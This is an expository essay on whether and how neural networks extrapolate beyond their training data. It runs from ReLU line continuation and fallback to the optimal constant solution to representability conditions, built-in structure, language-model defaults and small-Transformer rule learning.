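Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on the same examples of x², and all three fitted them almost equally well. At x = 200, the GELU network returns about 1,100 and the sigmoid network returns a value in the low twenties. This large difference comes from the activation function.

As in the kernel formula, the true answer at an input far from the training data does not affect the network's output there, so the output gives an engineer no evidence about that answer beyond what the training data gives.

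*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a sine wave and a Taylor polynomial that approximates it near zero. Between −π and π, the degree-nine polynomial differs from the sine by less than 0.01, so a network trained on either one on that interval would learn practically the same function. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9, so the network's output there can't be close to both.

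A ReLU network's distant outputs add no information to its nearer ones. The yard's network returns 15 metres at a speed of 4 and 21 metres at a speed of 5. The straight line through those two points also gives the network's answer at a speed of 20, which is 111 metres.

The output still reflects the level and slope of the data near the edge. The formula 6x − 9 would be reasonable if stopping distance rose at a constant rate with speed beyond 3 metres per second, but for these trains the rate increases with speed.

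Adding outside knowledge to the training loss helps only in the range of inputs where the loss applies it. Kumar trained a tanh network on ten measurements of an oscillation that gradually dies away, and added a penalty for violating the equation of motion at 30 moments within the first second. The network reproduced the exact solution throughout that second. After that, where no penalty applied, the predictions drifted away from the solution, and by the end of the next second they had stopped oscillating.

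## Outputs that fall back to an average answer

Networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, often behave differently from the yard's network. As their inputs become less like the training data, their outputs tend to drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the answer that would have the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to give every input the same answer. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this answer the optimal constant solution (OCS) and proposes that the drift is a general pattern, contrary to the common view that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

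### The best answer that ignores the input

The OCS is the constant c that minimises

(L(c, y₁) + L(c, y₂) + … + L(c, yₙ)) / n

where L is the loss and y₁ to yₙ are the training labels. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so anyone who has the labels and knows the loss can compute the OCS without training a network.

If the labels are 2, 4 and 9, always predicting 4 gives an average squared loss of (4 + 0 + 25)/3, or about 9.7. For any constant prediction c, the derivative of the average loss is 2 × (c − 5), where 5 is the mean of the labels. The loss is therefore lowest at c = 5, where it averages 26/3, or about 8.7. Under squared loss, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is always the mean label.

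Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show trucks. A network that always gives "cat" the probability p has an average loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9, and lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. The optimal constant solution (OCS) for cross-entropy is therefore the list of class frequencies.

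Some regression networks return a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of one number, which together describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their loss for one example is ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². For the labels 2, 4 and 9, the best constant mean is 5 and the best σ² is 26/3, so σ is about 2.9. (The formula in the paper's appendix omits the square root.)

The OCS, which Kang and colleagues interpret as a maximally cautious prediction, is cautious only with respect to the training labels. For 61 exact records from the yard, at speeds spaced evenly from −3 to 3, the mean stopping distance is 3.1 metres and the standard deviation is 2.8 metres. At a speed of 20, the true distance is 400 metres, more than 140 standard deviations above that mean.

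### The evidence from images and text

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar data of various kinds.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 (living things) | Other subclasses of the same classes |
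| BREEDS non-living-26 (objects) | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Images of skin lesions | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace portraits, labelled with age | Blurred portraits |

The image networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The researchers used DistilBERT, a small Transformer, for the reviews. They trained ordinary classifiers with cross-entropy, and age and skin-lesion models with the Gaussian loss. They also used squared loss to train networks to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the OCS for these rewards is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining.

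To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to tell its examples from the training examples. The OOD score is the average probability this model assigns to test examples being from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. They measured distance to the OCS with mean squared error in the reward task and with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in the other tasks.

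As the OOD score rose, the predictions moved closer to the OCS. The trend was fairly consistent across the three losses, both kinds of architecture, and images and text.

A simpler explanation for a classifier with equally common classes is that all its scores shrink towards zero. The scores then become equal and give equal probabilities, which are also the optimal constant solution (OCS). Results from Gaussian networks count against this as the full explanation. When Kang and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the predicted standard deviation grew as the images became more unfamiliar, although shrinking outputs would have made it smaller.

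The measurements have two weaknesses. A test set containing only one type of training example gets a high OOD score because it is easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network was trained on such examples. The researchers acknowledge this. They also kept only the misclassified reviews in the unfamiliar Amazon set to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may by itself have brought the predictions closer to the OCS.

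Outputs can move closer to the OCS and still be far from it. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested was less confident on house numbers than on its own test images, as the OCS account predicts. But its average confidence on house numbers was still 80%, while the OCS for ten equally common classes is 10%.

### How the signal fades

A small example shows how an unfamiliar input can lead to an average answer. Suppose the last layer of a network receives two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and computes

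output = 2φ₁ − 2φ₂ + 5

Three training inputs have the representations (0, 1.5), (0, 0.5) and (2, 0), which give outputs of 2, 4 and 9. An unfamiliar input has the representation (1.4, 1.4). This vector is almost as long as (2, 0), but the output is 5, because the output depends only on the bias and the difference between the two features, which is zero here. The output therefore equals the bias, which is the mean label.

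The bias equals the mean label because the weighted features, −3, −1 and 4, add up to zero over the training data. If they added up to anything else, the network would need a different bias to fit the same labels. In a real network the sum may not be zero, so researchers have to measure whether the biases produce the OCS.

Kang and colleagues measured it in a four-layer network for MNIST and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs. In each network, a layer multiplies the incoming representation φ by a weight matrix W and adds biases. They found three things:

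- In the later layers, the product Wφ became smaller as the rotation or noise increased, compared with its size for training images. The effect grew from layer to layer.
- A smaller share of the representation lay in the directions to which the next weight matrix responds most strongly.
- When they replaced the representation near the end of the network with zeros, so that only biases contributed from there on, the output closely matched the OCS.

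Small reductions in signal strength compound across layers. If each layer halves the strength of an unfamiliar signal relative to a familiar one, about 3% of that relative strength is left after five layers. The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions. They also appeared on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (a similar rescaling based on a batch of examples) and with neither.

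*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) supports part of this mechanism. It reports that, even in classifiers trained with plain cross-entropy, the features of unfamiliar images cluster near the origin, where all features are zero, rather than spreading over other sparsely populated regions, such as the boundaries between classes.

### What the theory proves

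Kang and colleagues also mathematically analyse a simplified case, a ReLU network without biases that separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The inputs have length at most 1, the loss for an example is e^(−y f(x)), and training proceeds in infinitely small steps until the network classifies every example correctly.

Earlier work had shown that this kind of training tends to produce small weights. It had also shown that when a network is deeper and wider than the task requires, the smallest weight matrices that can do the task are nearly "rank one". The output of a rank-one matrix depends on only one direction in its input, so any part of the input at right angles to that direction has no effect.

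Theorem 4.1 applies this to unfamiliar inputs. Each layer has one such direction. If the representations of the unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most ε along it, at any one layer, then the average size of the final output is at most roughly

C₀ × (ε + C₂^(−1/L) × √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. A companion result, Proposition 4.1, shows that the representations of familiar inputs must stay large if the network fits its training data and has enough of it.

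Kang and colleagues suppose, but do not prove, that unfamiliar inputs usually miss the important direction, since training never adjusts the network for them. The proof also assumes that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which the earlier work does not guarantee. The second term in the published bound approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so the bound does not force the output towards zero even when ε is zero. A tighter expression within the proof does shrink with depth, so this weakness looks fixable.

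Proposition 4.2 shows that when one bias is added to the final layer, training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels of the "margin points", the examples that the network classifies correctly by the narrowest margin. This bias is the constant that remains when the signal fades. If 60 of 100 margin points have the label +1 and 40 have −1, the sum is 20, and the bias favours +1.

The OCS also favours the more common class, so it agrees in direction with the bias if the margin points have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set. The mix may differ, because margin points are the hardest examples and a rare class could easily supply more than its share of them. The proposition also does not specify the size of the bias, so it explains the direction of the default better than its size.

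### Inputs that move predictions away from the average

The mechanism depends on unfamiliar inputs failing to activate what the network has learned, but some activate it strongly. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but the network's predictions for them were further from the OCS. The altered digits also had larger representations in every layer, probably because the method aligns those representations with the weights.

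Inputs don't have to be specially designed to produce this effect. When the researchers blurred the portraits, the UTKFace networks' age predictions moved towards the OCS. When they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the predicted ages rose and moved away from the OCS. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

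Both portraits are damaged versions of the same picture, and the OOD score rises with the damage in both. An engineer therefore can't tell from the score whether a prediction will move towards the average or away from it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain when the pattern holds.

### Why some outputs grow and others fall back

A ReLU network's output can drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs and still continue in a straight line far from the data. In the two-feature layer, the representation (1.5, 1.3) is nearly at right angles to the weights, and the output is 5.4, close to the average. The representation (150, 130) points in the same direction but is a hundred times as long, so the output is 45.

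So the output moves towards the bias as the representation turns away from the weights. Lengthening the representation has the opposite effect, unless its overlap with the weights is exactly zero. The simplified networks in Theorem 4.1 behave the same way. Without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10, and the theorem rules out such growth only by limiting the length of the inputs.

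This helps explain why the number of inputs matters. The yard's network has one input, so a speed of 20 lies in the same direction as a speed of 3 and switches on the same hidden units. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.03, so a random signal overlaps little with any particular weight vector. Real images are not random directions, so this is only a rough guide.

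The type of shift also matters. Blurring or rotating a photograph changes its content but keeps its pixel values within the permitted range. Hein and colleagues got their near-certain predictions by scaling up the pixel values, which changes only the length of the input vector.

Rocha and colleagues explain the two patterns by differences in architecture. Softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation layers limit the signals inside a network, and for distant inputs in high dimensions, little besides the bias contributes to the output. They therefore restrict their claim about unlimited growth to regression networks with neither normalisation layers nor a bounded output.

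A bounded output need not be an average one. A classifier can be 100% confident and still be within the limits of softmax. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² levelled off far above 3, the mean of x² over its training range. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues prove for layer normalisation limits the size of the output but doesn't place it at the mean label. Kang and colleagues also found the same fading signal in networks without any normalisation. Normalisation and bounded outputs rule out endless growth, but the drift towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) seems to depend mainly on lost overlap and on biases that happen to encode the average.

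### A plausible wrong answer

Rocha and colleagues argue that falling back to the average is in some respects more dangerous than visibly diverging, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion. They add that in both cases the network has not computed the rule that generated the data.

No train in the yard has ever needed more than 9 metres to stop, so a prediction of 111 metres might make the signalling engineer check it. A network that fell back to the OCS would return 3.1 metres, which looks normal for the yard but is even further from the true distance of 400 metres.

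Rocha and colleagues did not test how users react, and the strength of the argument depends on what users see. It is strongest for networks trained with squared loss, which output a single number. A Gaussian network that fell back to the OCS would also output a standard deviation of 2.8 metres, instead of the usual few centimetres. An image classifier might output nearly equal probabilities for ten classes, which would warn the user unless the software displays only the top class.

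When some classes are much more common than others, even the predicted probabilities can mislead. If 98% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is to predict "healthy" with 98% confidence. A network that falls back to the OCS on a scan from an unfamiliar machine gives a reassuring answer that contains almost no information about the patient.

But the average answer's error is limited if the true answers stay much as they were in training, whereas a straight line's error has no such limit. For example, always answering 5 gives an average squared error of 8.7 on the labels 2, 4 and 9, and the same error on any new cases whose answers have the same mean and spread.

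*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of harmless and harmful defaults in prior-fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN classifies a new row of a table without retraining, using labelled rows that the user supplies with it. Its attention mechanism gives each labelled row a weight proportional to e^s, where s measures the row's similarity to the new row, and then takes a weighted average of what the network has computed from the labelled rows.

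Suppose such a model averaged the labels 2, 4 and 9 directly. If the new row has a similarity of 5 to the row labeled 9 and 0 to the others, the row labeled 9 gets 98.7% of the weight and the answer is about 8.9. If all three similarities are equal, the answer is 5, which is the OCS for squared loss. Real PFNs average internal features and process them further, so their default may not exactly equal the OCS.

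Nguyen and colleagues prove that predictions approach a single constant when no labelled row is especially similar to the new ones. The proof covers one layer of attention and an extreme shift, and they present the result as the limit of a trend, not a description of any actual experiment. It also assumes that the similarities become nearly equal far from the data. Similarity is a product of the new row's encoding with the labelled rows, so if only the encoding's length increased, the similarities would differ more and the attention weights would become less equal.

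When a model always gives its default answer, its accuracy is the share of new cases that belong to the default class. In a census dataset, the unfamiliar group was women, fewer of whom had high incomes, so "low income" was right more often than before. In a dataset of forest types, the new cases came from a different elevation and were mainly subalpine species, so the default was usually wrong. The model had learned nothing about either group, and its accuracy depended on how common the default answer was in each.

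### What language models fall back to

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It trains on cross-entropy, so its OCS is the frequency of each token in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models default to these frequencies when they are very uncertain. It identifies hidden units in the final layer that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If every score equalled that logarithm, softmax would return the token frequencies, so these units can move a prediction towards the OCS or away from it.

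In Pythia 410M, a small open model, less certain predictions were also closer to the token frequencies. This correlation is weaker evidence than the units themselves, because almost any spread-out prediction is closer to a broad list of frequencies than a confident prediction is. The result is also not specific to unfamiliar inputs, since a model can be uncertain about familiar text, such as a sentence that could naturally end in many ways.

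*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a partial counterexample in a Transformer with 44 million parameters, trained on invented biographies that each gave a person's birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. The model first learned how common each value was and gave everybody the same average prediction, as the OCS account would suggest. Its performance then plateaued before it began to learn about individuals.

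Once the model had learned facts about the people in its training data, it no longer fell back to the average answer for people it had never encountered. It predicted wrong values with too much confidence, though less than it had for people in its training data. Such predictions can have a higher loss than the average answer. With 100 equally common birthplaces, the average answer gives each a probability of 1% and has a cross-entropy loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that gives 90% to one wrong city and divides the rest equally among the other 99 has a loss of about 6.9.

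One possible reason is that a new name may share parts with familiar names and so activate the mechanism that retrieves facts, much as impulse noise may activate a network's response to wrinkles. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Modern language models also go through finetuning, a later, much smaller round of training that teaches them to answer questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that this stage sets the default. Some finetuning questions require facts that the model did not learn earlier. The model can't easily learn the right answer to each of these, but it can lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. They therefore predict that the default is the constant that minimises the loss over the unfamiliar finetuning examples, not over all the training data.

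They tested this on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They rated each question's unfamiliarity by how poorly the model answered it before finetuning. In one version of the finetuning data, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four options. In another, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while those to familiar questions were still spread across all four.

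Both models favoured the correct option on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each option, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C. If half the finetuning questions were unfamiliar, the overall frequencies in the second version would be 12.5% each for A and D and 37.5% each for B and C. The ordinary OCS would match these overall frequencies, so the experiment distinguishes it from the proposed default.

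In a test with short trivia questions, two models learned to answer "I don't know" to the same number of finetuning questions. The first learned to give this answer to unfamiliar questions, and the other learned to give it regardless of familiarity. Only the first said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar.

The model's default response also depended on the reward when the researchers used reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When declining also lost 3 points, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when declining scored 0, it increasingly declined. Similarly, models trained to judge whether an answer was correct tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in their finetuning data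 were correct answers, and as wrong if all were wrong.

These experiments are the best evidence that a fallback answer can be chosen in advance, but they cover a narrow kind of unfamiliarity. The new questions came from the same source as the finetuning questions and differed only in whether the model knew the facts. According to the study, questions in a different form from the finetuning data tend to produce nonsense instead.

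A default learned in this way can look like a specific answer. If the unfamiliar finetuning questions all have detailed answers, the response that best imitates them is also detailed, even when the model lacks the facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation encourage such answers because they reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

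Finetuning can also make a language model default to refusing to answer, rather than to the average of its training text. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes internal connections in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that favour "can't answer" whenever the model is acting as an assistant. Other connections mark a name as unknown by default. Features that respond to familiar people or to questions with known answers suppress both defaults. As in the image networks, a constant determines the output when no learned signal overrides it.

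## When a network is right far from its training data

The yard's network gives the wrong stopping distance at 20 metres per second, but a network fitted to the same trains could give the right stopping time. The brakes take half a metre per second off the speed every second, so a train at speed x stops after 2|x| seconds. Two hidden units are enough to compute this:

2·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x)

At 20 metres per second the network returns 40 seconds, and at 200 it returns 400. Both answers are right, although the training records end at 3 metres per second. Neural networks can therefore sometimes extrapolate, but we still need to explain why the time is right when the distance is wrong.

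### Representability and observability

The difference comes from the two conditions that Rocha and colleagues set for a network to be right far from its training data. Representability means that the network can compute the true rule exactly, and observability means that the data determine which of the representable rules is the true one. Stopping distance fails representability because a ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, and x² is curved everywhere. Stopping time is representable because it consists of two straight pieces that meet at a speed of zero.

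The corner is observable only if it lies inside the range of the data. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval containing the corner extrapolates with essentially no error. If the yard had recorded only forward speeds, from 1 to 3, the straight line 2x would fit those records perfectly but give minus 40 seconds for a train rolling backwards at 20.

A network can represent the fifty-tooth sawtooth, but training data from only part of its range don't show the whole curve. The curve rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and repeats this pattern for fifty teeth. It has a corner at every whole number, so about a hundred hidden units can reproduce it exactly. If the training data stop at x = 6, they cover three teeth, and the last corner inside them is at x = 5. Past that corner, the network continues along the line 6 − x. At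 x = 7 it returns −1, where the curve is at its peak of 1, and at x = 100 it returns −94, where the curve is at 0. More examples between 0 and 6 would give no information about the other 94 corners.

Observability is also harder to satisfy than it looks. The stopping-time network could include the yard's spare hidden unit, max(0, x − 3), and still fit every record. So data from a limited range are never enough by themselves to determine a single ReLU function, even if they contain every corner. The training procedure must also prefer functions without additional corners outside the data, which Rocha and colleagues assume without stating.

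Training also finds the right weights only approximately. If the last slope comes out as 2.01 instead of 2, the stopping time is wrong by 0.17 seconds at a speed of 20 and by about 2 seconds at 200. This error is much less serious than the 289 metres missing from the stopping distance, but it still grows with speed.

### A linear rule needs data in every direction

When a network has several inputs, its training data have to cover directions as well as corners. Xu and colleagues prove two results about this for linear rules, such as y = 5x₁ + x₂, learned by extremely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a kernel that stays fixed during training.

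Without biases, every hinge passes through the origin, so the output follows a straight line along each ray from the origin, though the slope can differ between rays. A network with one input variable has only two rays, the positive and the negative numbers. If the rule is y = 3x, the only training example is 2 → 6, and we ignore the output of the untrained network, training produces the right answer for every positive x, however large. It produces zero for every negative x, because no hidden unit is active on both sides. Adding the example −2 → −6 corrects the negative side.

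Lemma 1 extends this to d inputs. If the training set contains d examples at right angles to one another and their opposites, the network learns the linear rule exactly and everywhere. With two inputs, the four examples (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough. Xu and colleagues checked the lemma by applying the kernel formula to 100 training sets of this kind, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

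The four examples do not rule out other functions by themselves. The function

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)

is zero at all four of them, so a ReLU network could add it to the right answer and still fit the data. At (1, −1) it equals −1, and the network would be wrong there. Training avoids this because it prefers the function with the smallest norm, and the proof shows that this is the linear one. Even in the best case, then, the network is right because its inductive bias happens to suit the rule.

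Few real datasets contain such carefully placed examples. Theorem 2 instead requires the support to contain a connected region that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube with the origin inside it. Under this condition, the network's function converges to the linear rule at every input as the number of examples grows. The examples may all lie close to the origin, because only their directions matter. Ordinary linear regression needs only d examples, none of them a linear combination of the others, because it can represent fewer functions than the network can.

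To test the condition, Xu and colleagues trained networks of ordinary width on 10,000 examples with up to 32 inputs. No training value exceeded 10 in size, and test values went up to 50. When the training data covered all directions, the networks extrapolated well across many depths, widths and learning rates. The error was much larger when some inputs were always positive or always negative, or when the first input was always 0.1.

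Holding an input at 0.1 during training breaks the condition because no example then lies in a direction where that input is negative. In a network with biases, training also cannot separate the effect of a constant input from that of a bias. Under the rule y = 5x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ from 0.1 to 10 should raise the output by 49.5, but if x₁ was always 0.1 in training, the examples do not determine how much the network's output will change. The network can generalise to larger values of x₂ but has no basis for generalising to new values of x₁.

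Xu and colleagues suggest that misleading correlations do harm in the same way. If the training photographs show camels only in deserts, they lack every direction that combines a camel with another background.

### Structure that designers supply

Few rules of practical interest are linear in the quantities people measure. Designers can still make a network extrapolate by building in the nonlinear part of the rule, so that the network only has to learn a nearly linear part. Xu and colleagues call this linear algorithmic alignment.

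One way to get correct predictions far from the training data is to match the activation function to the rule, as in the two-layer networks of squaring units that extrapolated quadratics. In the yard, such a network could predict 400 metres at a speed of 20. It would be right at any speed as long as stopping distance remained quadratic, but squaring units would not help with rules of another form. The other matches that Xu and colleagues tried worked under narrower conditions. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh curve only if the training range was wide enough, and cosine networks were hard to train with many inputs.

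A network whose units only partly match the target function can fit its training data well and still fail far from it. Rocha and colleagues used sine units to learn sin(x² + y²), where the units match the outer sine but not the squares inside it. The training loss was one to two orders of magnitude lower than with ReLU units. At unseen distances from the origin, the error was still between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for ReLU, for a function whose values stay between −1 and 1.

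Transforming the inputs can achieve the same thing without a new architecture. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how several bodies move under gravity, given their masses, positions and velocities. The networks did badly with unseen masses and distances. The researchers then computed, for each pair of bodies u and v,

mᵥ (xᵥ − xᵤ) / |xᵥ − xᵤ|³

where m is mass and x is position, and supplied the result as a further input. It contains no new information, but apart from a constant it is the pull of v on u, so the network only has to add and scale. Its predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. The researchers, of course, had to know the law of gravitation already, and the new input would not help with a force that followed a different law.

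Graph networks can mirror the steps of an algorithm. A graph network takes a set of nodes joined by edges and repeatedly updates the numbers stored at each node from those of its neighbours, using the same small network at every node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths in a similar way. At each step, it updates a node by adding each neighbour's distance from the start to the length of the connecting edge, and takes the smallest sum as the node's new distance. If one neighbour is at distance 3 and its connecting edge has length 4, and another is at distance 5 and its edge has length 1, the sums are 7 and 6, so the new distance is 6.

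If the graph network also takes the minimum over neighbours, the small network inside it only has to learn addition. Many graph networks sum over neighbours instead, so the small network has to approximate the minimum, which is not linear. Xu and colleagues tested both kinds on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and edge lengths, and the network with the built-in minimum extrapolated much better. The choice mattered less inside the training range, so an ordinary test set might not have revealed the difference.

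A network with the built-in step still needs varied training data. Xu and colleagues prove that a network with a built-in maximum can learn the right rule for finding a graph's highest degree, the largest number of edges at any node. But the proof requires training graphs with different degrees. In a ring, every node has degree 2, so a network trained only on rings can fit them all by always answering 2. In the experiments, networks trained on rings, ladders and other regular graphs did have higher errors.

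*Why Don’t Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?*, a blog post for drug designers, states that a model can only predict values within the range of its training set. Its example is Chemprop, a graph network trained to predict molecular weight on 750 molecules with weights below 400. On test molecules with weights between 500 and 800, nearly all its predictions stayed below 400, but linear regression extrapolated well.

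Zhou and Cheng replied on the same blog with *GNN’s can extrapolate for some properties, but there’s a trick*, in which they changed one setting. Chemprop computes a vector for each atom and then combines the vectors, which the original test did by averaging them. When they instead added the vectors and divided the sum by a constant, the same kind of network extrapolated well.

Two rings of carbon atoms show why. Cyclohexane has six CH₂ groups and weighs about 84, and cyclododecane has twelve and weighs about 168. Every carbon atom in both has the same surroundings, so all the atom vectors are identical. A network that averages them has to predict the same weight for both molecules. The sum is twice as large for the bigger ring, as is the weight. Heid (2023) reports more generally that an aggregation that grows with molecular size is crucial for predicting properties that also grow with size.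 Summing allows a network to extrapolate to larger molecules, but it gives no reason to trust the network on an unfamiliar element.

Building a symmetry into a network also protects it only against the changes in input that the symmetry covers. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. One kind of network computed r exactly and learned only how the output depends on r, so rotating the input could not change its answer. Its error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unseen angles. At unseen distances its error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of an ordinary network.

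The same paper generalises this into a rule for inspecting architectures. A computed quantity is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. In the rotation example, the angle drops out before it reaches any fitted component, but the distance does not. Similarly, a Hamiltonian network has the equations of energy conservation built in, so it conserves the energy function it has learned, but its predicted trajectories can still be wrong because that function is fitted.

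The designer can also use symbolic regression to search for the formula among combinations of operations such as addition, squaring and sine. If the search finds x² from the yard's records, its predictions are right at every speed for which that formula holds. Rocha and colleagues recovered sin(x² + y²) this way. A related method searches for logical rules. One such system, trained on integers from 0 to 6, found a program that works for integers of any size.

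This approach works far from the training data in every direction that the formula covers, but only if the search finds the right formula. The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length, and Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that current methods still miss a substantial share of known equations in benchmarks. The search also cannot find a formula that needs an operation the designer left out.

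### The thesis that only exact rules extrapolate

In most of these examples, a person supplied the decisive structure. Rocha and colleagues build on this pattern to argue that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. This means that the parts and operations of the computation must correspond to those of the mechanism for every admissible input. Computer arithmetic for x² meets this standard, apart from rounding, but a series of straight line segments fitted to x² does not. The computation need not use symbols or discrete values, so a program that computes exact probabilities also qualifies.

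The main argument is that a network succeeds far from its training data only when it can represent the rule exactly. Networks succeed on |x|, which they can compute exactly, but fail on x². A general shortage of data or weak optimisation would make them fail on both.

Small errors can build up over a chain of steps. If each of 20 steps doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001 of its own, the total can reach about 105. If every step is exact, there is no error to double, so the final result is exact too.

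The thesis is false if "generalises" means being accurate enough for some purpose, though it is close to true by definition if the word means agreeing exactly at any distance from the data. For example, an engineer who can tolerate an error of half a metre can use the yard's network up to a speed of 3.7, almost a quarter beyond the last record. Rocha and colleagues themselves accept that a sigmoid network can stay close to a curve that levels off, even though it has learned nothing about that part of the curve.

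Changes in architecture can also reduce error outside the training range without eliminating it. The combined sigmoid networks of Dakhmouche and Gorji reduced the average squared error there from 1.592 to 0.416 on a complicated periodic function and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecasting window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. A network can therefore be accurate enough to be useful without being exact, but that accuracy may not last far beyond the data.

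The word "exact" is also too strong. The formula x² is only roughly true of real brakes. Newton's law of gravitation is not exact either, yet engineers rely on it far beyond the observations Newton had. A defender of the thesis could plausibly reply that these formulas share enough structure with the real mechanism, but that makes structural equivalence a matter of degree, and it no longer follows that *only* exact rules extrapolate.

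For some tasks, nobody can write down the mechanism. Rocha and colleagues cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, either to write a program that solves a puzzle or to predict the answer directly. The programs were better at precise calculation and at combining several concepts, while direct prediction was better at vaguer perceptual concepts. This supports the thesis more for long chains of exact steps than for tasks such as recognising a cat.

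### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest objection is that large pretrained models solved previously unsolved mathematical problems in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). By July, another model had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Nobody knew these answers beforehand, so they cannot have been in the training data.

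The questions may still have been within the models' scope, because a problem can be new to mathematicians and yet resemble a model's training data in the ways that matter. Nobody outside the companies can easily check this, since the training data are vast and mostly secret. Researchers therefore also study small Transformers, for which they know exactly what the training data left out.

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) used a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray removed one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training loss, so the network never received the right output for it. If the hidden pattern is 111, the right output is 1, but the most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method that copies the most similar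 examples will be wrong.

The Transformer could still find the answer because Gray trained it to predict four steps in a row. A wrong value for the hidden pattern spoils the predictions for neighbouring cells one step later, and the loss covers many of those cells. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 networks had succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 succeeded. In a related task with a larger neighbourhood, all ten networks succeeded when they predicted several steps, and none did when they predicted only one.

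This disproves the claim that Transformers can only copy from similar examples. However, the training data did determine the right answer. Gray shows that two steps of the process are mathematically enough to determine the hidden value, though one step is not. The hidden pattern also occurs in the training inputs, and only its output is missing. In the terms of Rocha and colleagues, the rule was representable and, indirectly, observable from the data.

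Other studies tested networks on longer problems, new combinations and new kinds of prompt. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a Transformer trained on problems of at most four reasoning steps solved problems with more than four.

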